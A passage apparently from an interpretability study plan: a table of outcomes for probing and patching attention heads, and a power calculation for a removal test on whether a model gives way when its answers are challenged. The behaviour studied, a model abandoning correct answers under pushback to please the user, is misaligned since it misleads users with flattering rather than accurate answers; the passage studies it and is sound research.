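| Heads score high before it, but no higher than the wording baseline | The probes recognise the objection |
| Heads beat the baselines, but patching them changes nothing | The heads carry a forecast that the model doesn't use, or other components carry it too |
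| Patching changes the outcome more than the controls do | The heads help to determine whether the model gives way |

The experiment also has to be large enough for a negative result to be informative. With 150 questions, Aamir and Bin Adil's removal test had a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it would detect a 5-point change about 80% of the time. Detecting a 2.5-point change as reliably would take about 600 questions that the model first answers correctly, more than the 568 in their whole pool.
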